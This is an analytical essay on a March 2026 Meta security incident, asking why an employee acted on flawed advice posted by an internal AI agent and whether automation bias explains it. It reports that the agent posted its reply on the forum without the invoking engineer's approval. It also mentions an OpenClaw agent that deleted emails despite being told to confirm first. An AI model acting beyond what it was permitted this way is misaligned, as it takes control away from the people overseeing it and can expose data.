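# Why a Meta employee acted on a flawed AI-labeled answer in the March 2026 SEV1 incident

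## What happened, and what is known about the employee's decision?

In March 2026, a Meta employee followed incorrect technical advice that an AI agent had posted on an internal discussion forum. For about two hours afterwards, employees could access sensitive company and user data that they were not authorized to see. Meta classified the event as a SEV1, the second-highest level on its internal severity scale. The company also said that a disclaimer in the reply's footer identified it as the output of a bot.

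The employee has given no known public account of why they acted on the answer, so any explanation is an inference, and there are few published facts to support one. The employee may have shown automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight and to neglect contrary information or checks. But the advice may simply have looked sound, or a check may have seemed not worth the time.

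### The sequence of events

The incident began when a Meta employee (the asker) posted a technical question on an internal forum, according to Jyoti Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* in The Information, the first report of the episode. A software engineer colleague (the invoking engineer) then used an in-house AI agent to analyze the question. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can take actions such as posting a message as well as produce text. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton compared this agent to OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and said it was "within a secure development environment", according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

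After finishing its analysis, the agent posted a reply on the forum without the invoking engineer's approval. The Verge reported that the agent should have shown the reply only to that engineer, and that it was unclear whether the engineer ever planned to share it. Showing it only to the engineer would have given them a chance to correct the reply or drop it before it reached the asker. It is unknown whether the engineer saw the post before the asker acted on it, or knew enough about the problem to spot the error.

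The asker then carried out the advice, which was wrong. This set off what Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* called a "domino effect", and some engineers gained access to Meta systems that they had no permission to see. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* also described a chain reaction. Neither article described the individual steps. Other people may have taken further steps after the asker's, or a single change may have spread automatically through connected systems. Either could have been easier to foresee before making the change, depending on details that nobody has published.

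Meta closed the access after roughly two hours. No one has reported how the company noticed the problem, who reversed the change, or whether the asker raised the alarm.

Meta rated the March incident SEV1. Its scale runs from SEV0, the most severe, to SEV5, according to a Business Insider report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Meta pauses mandatory AI training program that tracked employee keystrokes*. In June 2026 Meta gave a lower rating, SEV2, to a separate leak that made private employee conversations and performance-related data more widely accessible inside the company than Meta had intended. The SEV1 rating gives some sense of how seriously Meta took the March incident, but it isn't evidence that the mistake behind it was obvious, because a change that looks minor can have severe effects.

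Several outlets compared the incident to one in February 2026, when Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to review her email inbox. The agent deleted messages even though she had told it to confirm before acting. By contrast, the agent in the SEV1 incident took no action beyond posting its answer, by Clayton's account, and the exposure required someone to act on it.

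### How far the sources can be trusted

The incident was widely covered, but on little evidence. The Information is the most credible source on the sequence of events because Mann worked from internal Meta communications and an incident report. The outlets that obtained statements from Meta are the next most credible. The Verge published Clayton's remarks at some length, and Meta also gave The Guardian a statement, which ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent, ended up exposing user data* quoted. These statements are on the record and come from people with access to the facts, but Meta has an interest in how the public divides the blame between its employee and its software.

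Most of the remaining reports repeat The Information. Engadget, The Decoder and Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* are useful for details of its reporting, but their agreement adds little because all three summarize the same article. Some coverage is even less direct. Techzine's *AI agent error leads to data breach at Meta* cites the outlet Trending Topics, which cites The Information.

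Accounts disagree about whether the agent exposed the data directly. If it did, there would be no employee decision to explain. In ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off-Script*, an article written with AI assistance, a single engineer posts the question and calls in the agent, and the agent's post itself opens access to the data. VentureBeat similarly presented the incident as an agent with valid credentials and privileged access taking actions that its operator had not approved.

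The better-sourced accounts say that an employee, not the agent, acted on the advice. Engadget and Privacy Guides both report this in their summaries of The Information's story, and Clayton told The Verge the same. Mann's opening sentence, in which the agent triggered the alert "by taking action without approval", may have suggested that the agent carried out the advice itself, but the unapproved action she went on to describe was the forum post. Meta has a motive to emphasize the employee's role, but its statement agrees with the reporting from its internal documents, and the account in which an employee acted is the one to accept.

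### The date, the duration and the person who acted

The incident most likely happened in the week of March 9 to 15, 2026, though the exact date is uncertain. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) lists it as March 18, and VentureBeat wrote of the "March 18 Meta exposure". But according to ComplexDiscovery, March 18, a Wednesday, is when Meta confirmed the incident to The Information, and Mann wrote that it had occurred "last week". The database probably recorded the date of publication.

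The Verge and Privacy Guides give the duration as "almost" two hours, and The Decoder as "nearly" two. ITPro, which credits The Information for the figure, has "over two hours". The other outlets drawing on that article put the figure at or just below two hours, so the duration was most likely slightly under two hours, and ITPro's wording looks like a slip. Those few minutes don't help explain the asker's decision. The time between the agent's post and the asker's action would matter more, because it would show whether the asker had time to test the answer carefully, but no outlet has reported it.

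The employee who acted on the advice was very probably the one who had posted the question. Privacy Guides says so outright, Engadget's account amounts to the same, and Techzine refers to the "original questioner". The Verge wrote only that "an employee" followed the advice, which could mean a third person who came across the thread but is also consistent with the other accounts. The Decoder's phrase, "a second employee", fits either reading.

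Whether the person who acted was the asker or a passer-by matters to the explanation. A passer-by would have chosen to apply advice from someone else's thread. The asker had a problem to solve, had requested help where colleagues normally give it, and received an answer to that question. Clayton called the person who acted an "engineer", so the asker was presumably technically trained, but nobody has reported their field or how much experience they had with the system concerned. Clayton also said that the employee interacting with the system knew it was a bot, though whether that statement refers to the asker is open to dispute.

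### The consequences, and the "additional issues"

Meta's main assurance to several outlets was that "no user data was mishandled". This does not cover company data, and it could be true even if unauthorized employees were able to open files they should not have seen. A source cited by Engadget went somewhat further, saying there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access or that the data had become public. The Decoder attributes a similar statement to Meta's spokesperson. Engadget's writer reasonably added that the outcome may have been due to luck more than anything else. The absence of harm afterwards does not show how much risk the asker took, and the SEV1 rating does not show how visible that risk was.

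The asker's action was also not the only cause. According to Engadget, Meta's internal report indicated that unspecified additional issues had led to the breach. Privacy Guides instead reports that "the employee" told The Information that other security issues had contributed to the severity of the incident. The two accounts differ on the source, and on whether the other issues helped cause the exposure or made it worse. Engadget's attribution is more plausible, since Mann is known to have seen an incident report. Read literally, Privacy Guides' sentence means that an employee involved in the incident, perhaps the asker, spoke to a reporter, but the writer more likely summarized the original carelessly. Even if the literal reading is correct, the remark doesn't explain why the asker followed the advice.

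If the data became accessible only because of the additional issues, the step taken by the employee who asked the question might ordinarily have done little harm. The employee could have correctly judged the step to be low-risk in itself but misjudged the state of the systems around it. The step may also have been reckless under any conditions, with the other issues only increasing the exposure. The published facts do not show which of these is true.

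### What has never been published

Meta has released no detailed account of the incident. ComplexDiscovery noted that the company had not disclosed specific remediation steps or policy changes, and VentureBeat wrote that nobody had yet explained the exposure publicly "at a forensic level". Techzine reported that Meta had stressed the need for further measures, without naming any.

Katie Paul of Reuters, drawing on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people, later found that Meta had spent the first half of 2026 planning to hand much of its employees' daily work to AI agents. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* summarizes some of her findings. An internal post from April warned of unchecked agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions" that people would probably not take. Major incidents, both technical failures and security lapses, had risen 40% from the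 previous year, and the time staff spent dealing with them had risen 70%. The Next Web's account does not mention the March incident, and the April warning concerns agents that act on systems directly, whereas the agent in March gave advice. The findings suggest that the asker worked at a company where agents were common and incidents were increasing, but they do not show what the asker thought of the agent's reply.

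For that, one would need facts that are missing from the public record:

- The question. Its wording would indicate how much the asker already understood, and whether the problem was routine or lay outside the asker's usual work.
- The advice. An answer with a plain error in it calls for a different explanation from one that a specialist would have found convincing. The Verge says only that the information was inaccurate.
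- The setting or system that the asker changed. "Misconfiguration" is a fair inference, because people gained access that they should not have had after someone carried out technical advice. It is not a published technical finding. The asker may have edited a permission, run a command with side effects or moved data to a less restricted place, and these differ greatly in how much warning they give.
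- The data exposed. The Information refers to sensitive company and user data. ComplexDiscovery lists proprietary code, business strategies and user-related datasets, but the first-hand reports do not support that level of detail.
- Any check that the asker made. Clayton's remark that the engineer could have done "other checks" leaves open whether there had been any at all. A test that came back clean and no test whatsoever would both fit the public record.
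- The asker's own account: what the asker believed about the source of the reply, how confident the asker was in it, and whether a deadline or a blocked task made waiting for a second opinion costly.

Without that last item, even ordinary wording in the coverage goes beyond the evidence. Nik Kairinos, chief executive of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent had needed no privileged access to cause a breach and "just needed a human to trust its output". The first claim follows from Meta's account, but the second is a theory about why the asker acted. The reports establish that the asker acted on the output, but not that the asker trusted it. People also act on advice they half believe when they seem to have little to lose by trying it.

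## Did the employee know the answer came from an AI?

The asker probably knew at some point that an AI agent had written the answer. It is much less certain that the asker had this in mind when making the change, and the two published accounts conflict. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said the asker knew. Gizmodo reported that the asker thought the advice came from a colleague. If Gizmodo is right, the asker did not knowingly trust a machine, so automation bias does not explain the change.

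### The two accounts

Clayton told The Verge that "the employee interacting with the system was fully aware" of communicating with a bot. As evidence, Clayton cited a disclaimer in the footer of the agent's post and "the employee's own reply on that thread".

Gizmodo's *Meta Is Building an Encrypted Chatbot After AI Agents Went Rogue*, which summarizes The Information's story, gives a contrary account. In its account, the agent ended up "posting a response as the engineer", and the asker acted on it "thinking it was coming from a fellow Meta employee". The Decoder drew on the same story but did not mention any mistaken belief. It wrote that the post "was at least labeled as AI-generated".

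The accounts disagree about what the asker believed, but not necessarily about how the post appeared. Gizmodo makes claims about both, and its claim about the post's appearance is compatible with an AI label. An agent that works through an employee's account may post under that employee's name, and the software may still add a disclaimer at the bottom. A reader would then see a colleague's name first and the AI notice last.

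### Whom was Clayton describing?

"The employee interacting with the system" could mean either the asker or the invoking engineer. On its face, the phrase fits the invoking engineer, who was using the agent. Clayton also switched from "employee" to "engineer" partway through, calling the person who made the change "the engineer that acted on that". A careful speaker might switch nouns to distinguish two people.

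Clayton more likely meant the asker. The engineer who invoked the agent had done so deliberately, so no footer was needed to show that this engineer knew it was a bot. The disclaimer was relevant to the person who read the advice and followed it. The switch between "employee" and "engineer" proves little, since The Verge used the two words the other way round, with an "engineer" running the agent and an "employee" acting on the answer. Gadget Review's *Meta’s AI Agent Triggers Security Breach in Hours-Long Incident* also took Clayton to mean the person who acted, writing that "the engineer knew it was a bot response", but this is one outlet's interpretation of the statement and adds no evidence.

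If Clayton did mean the invoking engineer, the statement shows that there was a footer to read, but not what the asker believed. The invoking engineer would then have written the reply in the thread, perhaps to tell colleagues where the answer had come from. Such a note would have given the asker a second warning if it was posted before the change.

Even on the likelier reading, the evidence is weaker than "fully aware" suggests. Clayton inferred the asker's awareness from the footer and the reply, and did not say that the asker had confirmed it to Meta. The footer shows that the information was on the page, but not that the asker read it.

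The reply is better evidence because the asker wrote it, but Meta hasn't published its wording or timing. If the asker sent the bot a follow-up question before making the change, they clearly knew the answer came from an AI. If they wrote after the change that the bot's advice had broken something, the reply would show only that they knew by then. No published source establishes whether the reply came before the change.

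Clayton added that the incident would not have happened if the engineer had "known better, or did other checks". "Known better" could refer to the technical subject or to whether to rely on a bot. If Clayton meant the technical subject, Meta was attributing the mistake to a lack of expertise, and an asker could lack expertise whether or not they knew who wrote the answer.

### Which account deserves more weight?

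Meta is far better placed to know than any news outlet. It presumably has the thread and the system logs, and it can question both employees. Inventing the claim about the footer would also have been risky, because The Information already had internal messages about the incident and other employees may have been able to open the thread.

Meta also benefits if the asker knew, because that would mean an employee disregarded a notice, rather than that Meta had deployed software whose posts its own staff could mistake for a colleague's. Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, wrote that the spokesperson was "shifting the blame to human error", and Information Age's headline, *Meta, AWS blame human error after AI agents go rogue*, gave a similar reading. Meta's interest in the wider incident is less clear, and Landymore thought nobody could tell whether the company would rather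 play it down or use it to build excitement about AI.

The claim that the employee knew the answer came from an AI seems to have reached the public only through The Verge. Down (2026), in *Meta AI agent’s instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees*, reports that Meta's spokesperson stressed to The Guardian that a human could also give erroneous advice. Her article does not mention a label or what the employee knew, though she may have left that out.

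It is also unclear whether anyone outside Meta has confirmed the label. The Decoder credits The Information for its report as a whole but does not say who described the post as labeled. Particle.news' *Meta Probes Sev 1 Security Incident After Rogue Internal AI Exposed Data* attributes that description to a company spokesperson. Particle.news is an aggregator and therefore a weak source, but if it is correct, the reports of a label in The Verge and The Decoder both came from Meta. The label still very probably existed, because Meta could easily check, no outlet has denied it, and even Gizmodo's account does not rule it out.

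Gizmodo's claim about the asker's belief is the weakest part of either account. The asker has not spoken publicly, so the claim would have to come from the internal documents by way of The Information. If The Information had reported that the agent fooled an employee into thinking it was a person, other writers would probably have repeated such a striking detail. Engadget, Privacy Guides and OODA Loop's *Meta is having trouble with rogue AI agents* did not, although the OODA Loop piece otherwise describes the asker's actions much as Gizmodo does. The Information opened its story by reporting that the agent "posted a response in the discussion forum", without saying under whose name. Gizmodo's writer most likely learned that the agent had posted as the engineer and inferred the asker's belief from that.

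This argument from silence is limited because the summaries are short, and Engadget and Privacy Guides also leave out the label. It makes Gizmodo's claim less credible but doesn't disprove it.

Paul Drecksler wrote in Shopifreaks' *Meta’s rogue AI agent triggered a two-hour security breach* (2026) that the incident had led "the engineer involved" to call for clearer labeling of AI-generated responses in internal forums, and for agents to request explicit permission before acting on a user's behalf. The call for *clearer* labels suggests that there was a label and that somebody close to the incident thought it inadequate. But Drecksler names no source for this, no other outlet has reported it, and it is unclear which engineer he meant. The demand about permission sounds more like the engineer who invoked the agent, which had posted without asking. If the asker wanted clearer labels, the remark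 would be the closest thing to a first-hand hint that the asker hadn't noticed the footer.

### Three things the asker may have believed

The evidence leaves room for three states of mind, and they call for different explanations of the decision.

**The asker knew, and relied on the AI.** The asker may have read the footer and followed the advice without thinking anyone had vouched for it. This fits Clayton's statement easily, and ITPro assumed something like it in a headline about an engineer who "trusted advice from an AI agent". It would also explain why the label did not stop the asker, who would have learned nothing new from it. This is the only possibility that is clearly a case of trusting a machine, though even here the asker may only have half believed the answer.

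**The label was there, but the asker did not notice or consider it when making the change.** Because a footer comes after the advice, someone scanning the post for the command to run could stop reading before reaching the label. The asker had also put the question on a forum where people normally answer, and if the post appeared under the invoking engineer's name, the most prominent sign of authorship pointed to a person. The asker could also have seen the label on first reading but not had it in mind when making the change later.

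If this happened, The Decoder could be right about the label and Gizmodo could be right about the belief. Clayton's evidence would also fit if the asker's reply in the thread came after the change. The asker would then have been mistaken about who wrote the answer, and would have trusted it as people ordinarily trust colleagues.

**The asker may have known that an AI wrote the reply but assumed that the colleague who invoked the agent had reviewed it.** The agent was meant to show its answer only to that colleague, so the asker could reasonably suppose that the colleague had chosen to post it on the forum. An asker who understood the tool would therefore have had more reason to assume a review than one who did not. A label saying only that AI generated the text would not have corrected the assumption, because people often post AI-written text that they have read and approved.

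The explanation that reconciles the most testimony is that the asker assumed a person had reviewed the answer. The asker could have been "fully aware" that a bot wrote the words and still have thought of the advice as coming from a fellow employee, believing that a colleague had vouched for it. The asker would then have relied on a human check that had not happened before the agent posted. Even someone with a low opinion of AI could have made this mistake, because it was about how the answer reached the forum.

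However, no outlet has reported that the asker believed a colleague had approved the answer. Clayton's phrase about "communicating with" a bot, if it describes the asker accurately, suggests a direct exchange with the agent more than advice passed on by a colleague. If agents at Meta were already posting answers unprompted, the asker also had less reason to think anyone had approved this one.

If Clayton was describing the asker, and the reply in the thread came before the change, then the asker knew the answer came from an AI and the footer was not the problem. Both conditions are plausible, but only the first has much support in the published record. It is even harder to tell whether the asker trusted the AI's answer on its own or assumed it had been reviewed, because Clayton's statement is consistent with either.

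### What evidence would settle it

Meta probably has most of the evidence needed to answer this question. The most useful facts would be when the reply appeared in the thread, who wrote it, and when the asker made the change. If the asker addressed the bot as a bot before making the change, that would show they hadn't mistaken it for a person. If the only reply came after the change, Clayton's better piece of evidence would be much weaker.

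The wording of the asker's reply could then help separate the remaining possibilities. If the asker thanked the engineer who invoked the agent for looking into the problem, that would suggest they thought a colleague was behind the answer. A technical question to the agent itself would suggest they were relying on the AI, though people sometimes question a tool while assuming its user is watching.

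A screenshot of the post as the asker saw it would show whose name and picture appeared at the top, how prominent the footer was, and what it said. If the footer said that no person had reviewed the answer, it would be much less likely that the asker assumed someone had. It would also matter whether the asker read the full post or a shortened version, such as a notification, that might have cut off the footer.

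Earlier threads on the same forum would help show what the asker could reasonably expect. If agents often replied there under employees' names, regular users may have learned to look for the footer. If such replies were rare, users would ordinarily have assumed that the named colleague wrote the post. The threads might also show whether employees usually checked AI answers before sharing them.

Finally, the asker's own account would be most valuable in a message written before anyone discovered the exposure. Once the investigation began, an asker worried about blame had a reason to remember the answer as coming from a colleague, just as Meta had a reason to emphasize the footer.

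## Was this automation bias, or a reasonable bet that failed?

The published facts do not establish that the asker showed automation bias. The bias typically leads people to follow wrong advice from an automated system, but anyone who skips checks that usually take more effort than they save will occasionally do the same. The two explanations differ on why the asker missed the error.

### What the term covers

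The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in research on pilots and cockpit computers. They used it to mean relying on automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information and processing it carefully. This shortcut often works well. In *Automation*, the final report on a research project for NASA, Skitka acknowledged that automated aids are generally accurate and attributed the problem to "indiscriminate or inappropriate reliance" on them.

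Skitka distinguished omission errors from commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite contrary indications from other sources.

The asker's act outwardly resembles a commission error, because an automated system recommended a wrong step and the asker took it. It would have been an omission error if, for example, a security team had missed the exposure because its monitoring software raised no alarm. No outlet has reported anything like that.

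*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) uses "complacency" to mean that a person who should be watching an automated system checks it less often than some standard requires, and performance visibly suffers. The paper treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems in which attention plays the central part. The term doesn't fit the asker well, because they had a single message to evaluate and no running system to supervise. It would better fit the invoking engineer, whose agent posted without approval, if that engineer was supposed to be watching it.

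Some recent writers use "automation bias" more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a person's tendency to over-rely on an automated system. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) is a little more specific, describing users who give automated recommendations too much weight and verify less for themselves. If the term covers every harmful use of AI advice, it fits the incident but does not explain it. On a stricter reading, the term means that the asker gave the advice more weight than it deserved, or neglected an available check, because a machine had produced the advice. This reading is the one worth testing because its claim about the cause could be false.

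### Why the form of the act is not enough

Even an unbiased employee could have acted on the agent's answer. If the answer would have looked right to anyone with the same training, and there was no quick way to test it, the employee who asked the question followed bad advice for lack of knowledge, and would probably have followed the same advice from a colleague or a manual.

A commission error, as Skitka defines it, also requires that other information was available, and no outlet has described any. Clayton's remark about "other checks" implies that some existed, but it does not show how long they would have taken or whether they would have exposed the error.

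Skitka asked whether automation bias "is in fact, a bias". She had good evidence of bias in omission errors. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task, some with an automated monitoring aid and some without. The aid failed to flag six events that called for a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Both groups faced the same events, so the aid's presence must have made the difference. This comparison isn't possible for commission errors, because a person without an aid cannot follow its wrong directive.

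Skitka therefore ran three more studies, using written scenarios and a total of 200 students. In each scenario, a computer and a set of ordinary gauges disagreed about an aircraft engine, a car or a nuclear reactor. She told the students how reliable each source was and had them choose which to follow. She scored a choice for the computer as +1 and a choice for the gauges as −1, so an average of zero meant no preference. The averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. In the aircraft scenario, the great majority chose the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people who make commission errors have probably failed to look at the other sources, since the students who saw both sources did not favor the computer.

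Her students were making hypothetical choices with the reliability figures on the page, and the asker presumably had no such figures. Still, the result suggests that if the asker showed automation bias, they more likely didn't check the answer than saw contrary evidence and dismissed it. The available coverage is consistent with this, because no outlet has mentioned a warning that the asker overrode. But someone who had judged that checking wasn't worth the trouble would also have skipped the check.

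Students in the car and reactor scenarios also showed a preference for action. One source indicated a need to act while the other implied doing nothing, and students tended to favor the first, whether it was the computer or the gauges. This preference appeared in the car scenario only when pulling over was safe, and it was stronger in the reactor scenario when doing nothing might release radiation. The asker had an unsolved problem and a reply that proposed a step. If the step looked harmless, the asker may have tried it because they preferred doing something to doing nothing, regardless of whether a machine wrote the reply.

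### Overreliance and appropriate reliance

Studies of AI advice use the term "reliance" more often than "bias". *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines overreliance in the usual way, as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or delegating a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

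The asker overrelied by the first half of that definition, because the output was incorrect and the asker acted on it. But this would be true however carefully the asker had thought about the output beforehand.

It would also be true whether or not the asker trusted the agent. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats reliance as a behavior and trust as an attitude. Trust makes reliance more likely, but people can rely on advice without trusting it.

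Schemmer and colleagues also proposed two measures of how well people rely on advice. In their procedure a person answers a question alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. The measures are:

- **Relative AI reliance.** Take all the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. The measure is the share of them in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
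- **Relative self-reliance.** Take all the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. The measure is the share of them in which the person kept the original answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Perfect scores are unlikely in practice, so Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI perform better together than either would alone.

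The researchers tried the measures on 200 people who had to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Participants who saw the advice without an explanation scored 29.59% on relative AI reliance and 71.87% on relative self-reliance. They abandoned a correct answer in more than a quarter of the cases where the AI contradicted it, but they turned down good advice far more often. Someone who acts on wrong AI advice may therefore reject correct advice at other times.

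Neither measure can be applied to the asker with any confidence, because both need a first answer. The asker may not have had one, since people generally post a question because they don't know the answer. If the asker did have an idea, it may have been wrong and the agent may have confirmed it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses the same scheme, cautions that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first answer matches the advice. The asker may instead have exchanged one wrong idea for another, which neither measure counts. Only an asker who gave up a right answer would have overrelied in Schemmer and colleagues' sense, and that is the least likely position for someone asking for help.

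The measures are also shares of many cases, and the public record contains one. A single mistake is compatible with a very good score.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the conventional practice of judging reliance by whether the AI happened to be right, because it leads to contradictions. In some experiments, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers sorted the mistakes by whether the AI was right, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should have followed it less.

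Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the person's own judgment and the AI's recommendation differ. A person over-relies if that probability is higher than it would be for a rational decision-maker with the same information. Guo and colleagues then separate the loss from following the AI too often overall from the loss from following it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Their definition, too, assumes that the person has a prediction to compare with the AI's.

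*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) draws a similar distinction between outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted correct advice or rejected incorrect advice. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person deferred to the AI when it could be expected to do better than they would.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent answers 95 of every 100 questions of some kind correctly, an engineer working alone would get 60 right, and nothing indicates which five of the agent's answers are wrong. If the engineer can only follow the agent or work alone, following the agent every time is the best policy. It will still produce five errors, which a grader would record as overreliance when judging by outcomes but not when judging by strategy.

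Besides following the agent or relying on their own judgment, however, the asker could have checked the agent's answer before acting on it. Whether skipping the check was reasonable depends on how much effort the check would have taken and how much harm it might have prevented.

### When a check is worth its cost

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats overreliance as the result of a strategic choice in which people weigh, often unconsciously, the effort and time a task demands against what they stand to gain by engaging with it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) builds the same idea into a simulation, in which each user solves a task alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or spends effort verifying it. The simulation assumes that people make this trade-off, so it isn't evidence that the asker did, but it makes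 the rival explanation precise enough to work through.

Let *c* be the cost of a check, *p* the chance that the advice is harmful, *d* the chance that the check would catch the harm, and *L* the loss if harmful advice goes through. Someone who skips the check faces an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Someone who checks pays *c* for certain and still faces the harms that the check would miss, an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is the cheaper course when

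*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

The right-hand side is the expected saving from the check. The figures below are invented, and the unit is hours of engineers' time. A check takes half an hour (*c* = 0.5) and catches 80% of harmful advice (*d* = 0.8).

| Loss if harmful advice goes through (*L*) | Expected saving if *p* = 1% | Expected saving if *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.04 hours | 0.08 hours |
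| 50 hours | 0.4 hours | 0.8 hours |
| 500 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |

Suppose acting on an answer has a 1% chance of causing harm, and checking it takes half an hour. If an engineer expects to lose five hours to a mistake, the check saves about two and a half minutes on average, so skipping it is sensible. If the mistake would take 500 hours, the check saves four hours on average, and skipping it is hard to defend. The check breaks even at a loss of 62.5 hours.

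An AI label could change the decision in the 50-hour case. At *p* = 1%, the check saves 0.4 hours and isn't worth making. If the label leads the reader to put the chance of harm at 2%, the saving rises to 0.8 hours and the check becomes worthwhile. The same label wouldn't change the decision for a loss of 5 or 500 hours. Nor would a label change it if the reader already knew that the answer came from an AI and had allowed for that.

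The formula assumes that an error causes no further loss once someone catches it, and that checks never lead people to throw out good advice. It also treats a 1% chance of losing 500 hours as equivalent to a certain loss of five. A company holding other people's data may reasonably give rare disasters more weight than that, and want checks that the formula wouldn't justify.

The engineer does all the work of the check, while colleagues, the company and its users bear most of the loss from a flawed answer. Suppose the loss is 500 hours and a tenth of it would fall on the engineer, in cleaning up and explaining. The check would save the company four hours on average but the engineer only 0.4, less than the half hour it takes. An engineer who counted only their own time would skip a check that was well worth making for the company. Skipping it would be a reasonable bet for the engineer, though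 a poor one for everyone else, and would not require a mistaken view of the AI.

### Reasonable on what estimates?

The calculation is only as accurate as its inputs, which the asker had to estimate, probably in a few seconds and without thinking of them as numbers. Each estimate could have been wrong for a different reason.

The potential loss was perhaps the easiest part of the bet to misjudge. If the additional issues mentioned in Meta's internal report turned a minor change into a major exposure, what looked like a five-hour risk was in fact a 500-hour one. The asker could have made that mistake about Meta's systems just as easily with a colleague's advice. But if the change plainly affected who could open user data, and the asker could see that, then the bet was a bad one, because the potential loss was large enough to be worth half an hour of checking.

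Automation bias would mainly distort the asker's estimate of *p*. An asker who thought an answer was safer than it was because a computer produced it could calculate correctly from that estimate and decide to skip the check. To an observer, this decision would look the same as a reasonable bet.

The reply may have given the asker little help in estimating *p*. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading language models statistics that were too weak to support a claim about cause and effect. When the prompts called for academic scrutiny, the models held back from such claims in 91.7% to 100% of trials, depending on the model. When the prompts called for practical advice, they held back in only 6.7% to 18.3%. An engineer in that experiment could have learned very little about risk from a confident tone. However, the scenarios concerned the effects of AI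 adoption on organizations, which is very different from configuring an internal system, and the agent at Meta may have run on a different model.

Experience is a better guide to *p*, provided that people check answers often enough to gain it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* assumes that users who verify an answer learn more about the AI's quality than users who accept it, and that users who don't verify record a better result than the true one. Both assumptions are plausible. Someone who has accepted dozens of answers without testing them, and has heard of no trouble, may mistake what is mostly a lack of complaints for a track record. The bet then seems reasonable to them, but their evidence is unreliable because they haven't been checking.

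These possibilities make it harder to separate "bias" from a "reasonable bet." An asker could have weighed the tradeoffs sensibly but used a value of *p* that automation bias had lowered, so signs that the asker was trying to save time or effort don't prove there was no bias.

### How the outcome colors the judgment

Everyone who has commented on the asker's decision already knew the outcome. Two well-established findings in psychology suggest that this knowledge makes the decision look worse than it did at the time.

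Baruch Fischhoff described hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people accounts of events such as a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the event had turned out. Those people rated the reported outcome as more likely than people who had not been told, even when asked to answer as though they did not know it. The same bias leads people judging the asker's decision to overestimate *p*, so that an error with a 1% chance of causing harm seems, afterward, to have been likely to cause it.

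Outcome bias is a separate effect. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to judge decisions, many of them medical, after telling them the odds and what the decision-maker knew. People rated the same decision higher when it ended well than when it ended badly. A bad outcome can therefore lower people's rating of a decision even if their estimate of *p* doesn't change.

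Both effects could have influenced Clayton's suggestion that other checks would have prevented the incident, though it may well be true. Even so, such a check could have been a waste of time given the odds the asker faced. Otherwise, every accident would show that someone should have checked. If the chance of harm was 1%, then for this one incident there were about 99 similar decisions that ended without harm and got no newspaper coverage.

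The way researchers collect AI incidents can introduce the same slant. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) includes instructions for a language model that sorts incidents by whether they involve overreliance. One criterion is that users did not question or verify outputs that "turned out to be wrong". The instructions sensibly exclude cases in which an AI system made an error but no person over-relied on it. But a reasonable decision to skip a check would still meet the criterion whenever the output proved wrong. The March incident could easily qualify, but its inclusion would not show whether the asker had been careless.

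The outcome is still relevant, because harm is some evidence that the risk was high. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all changes like the asker's carry a 1% chance of harm and half carry a 10% chance. Once a change has caused harm, the probability that it was one of the riskier ones rises from 50% to about 91%. So the asker's change was probably more dangerous than the average change at Meta, but the outcome doesn't show whether the asker could have seen that beforehand.

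### Telling the two explanations apart

The most direct evidence would be how the asker normally treated advice from people. Automation bias is an effect of advice coming from a machine, so identifying it requires a comparison with another source. If the asker usually tested colleagues' suggestions before applying them but had stopped testing the agent's, that would strongly support automation bias. If the asker applied both kinds without testing, a general habit or a shortage of time would be a better explanation. Meta could look for this evidence in the asker's earlier forum threads and change records.

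How long the available checks took would matter nearly as much. On the invented figures above, a one-minute preview of the change would have been worth making for any loss greater than about two hours, so saving time would hardly explain why an engineer skipped it. The reasonable-bet explanation becomes much more credible if the only real check was to wait until the next day for a specialist while a blocked task held up other people.

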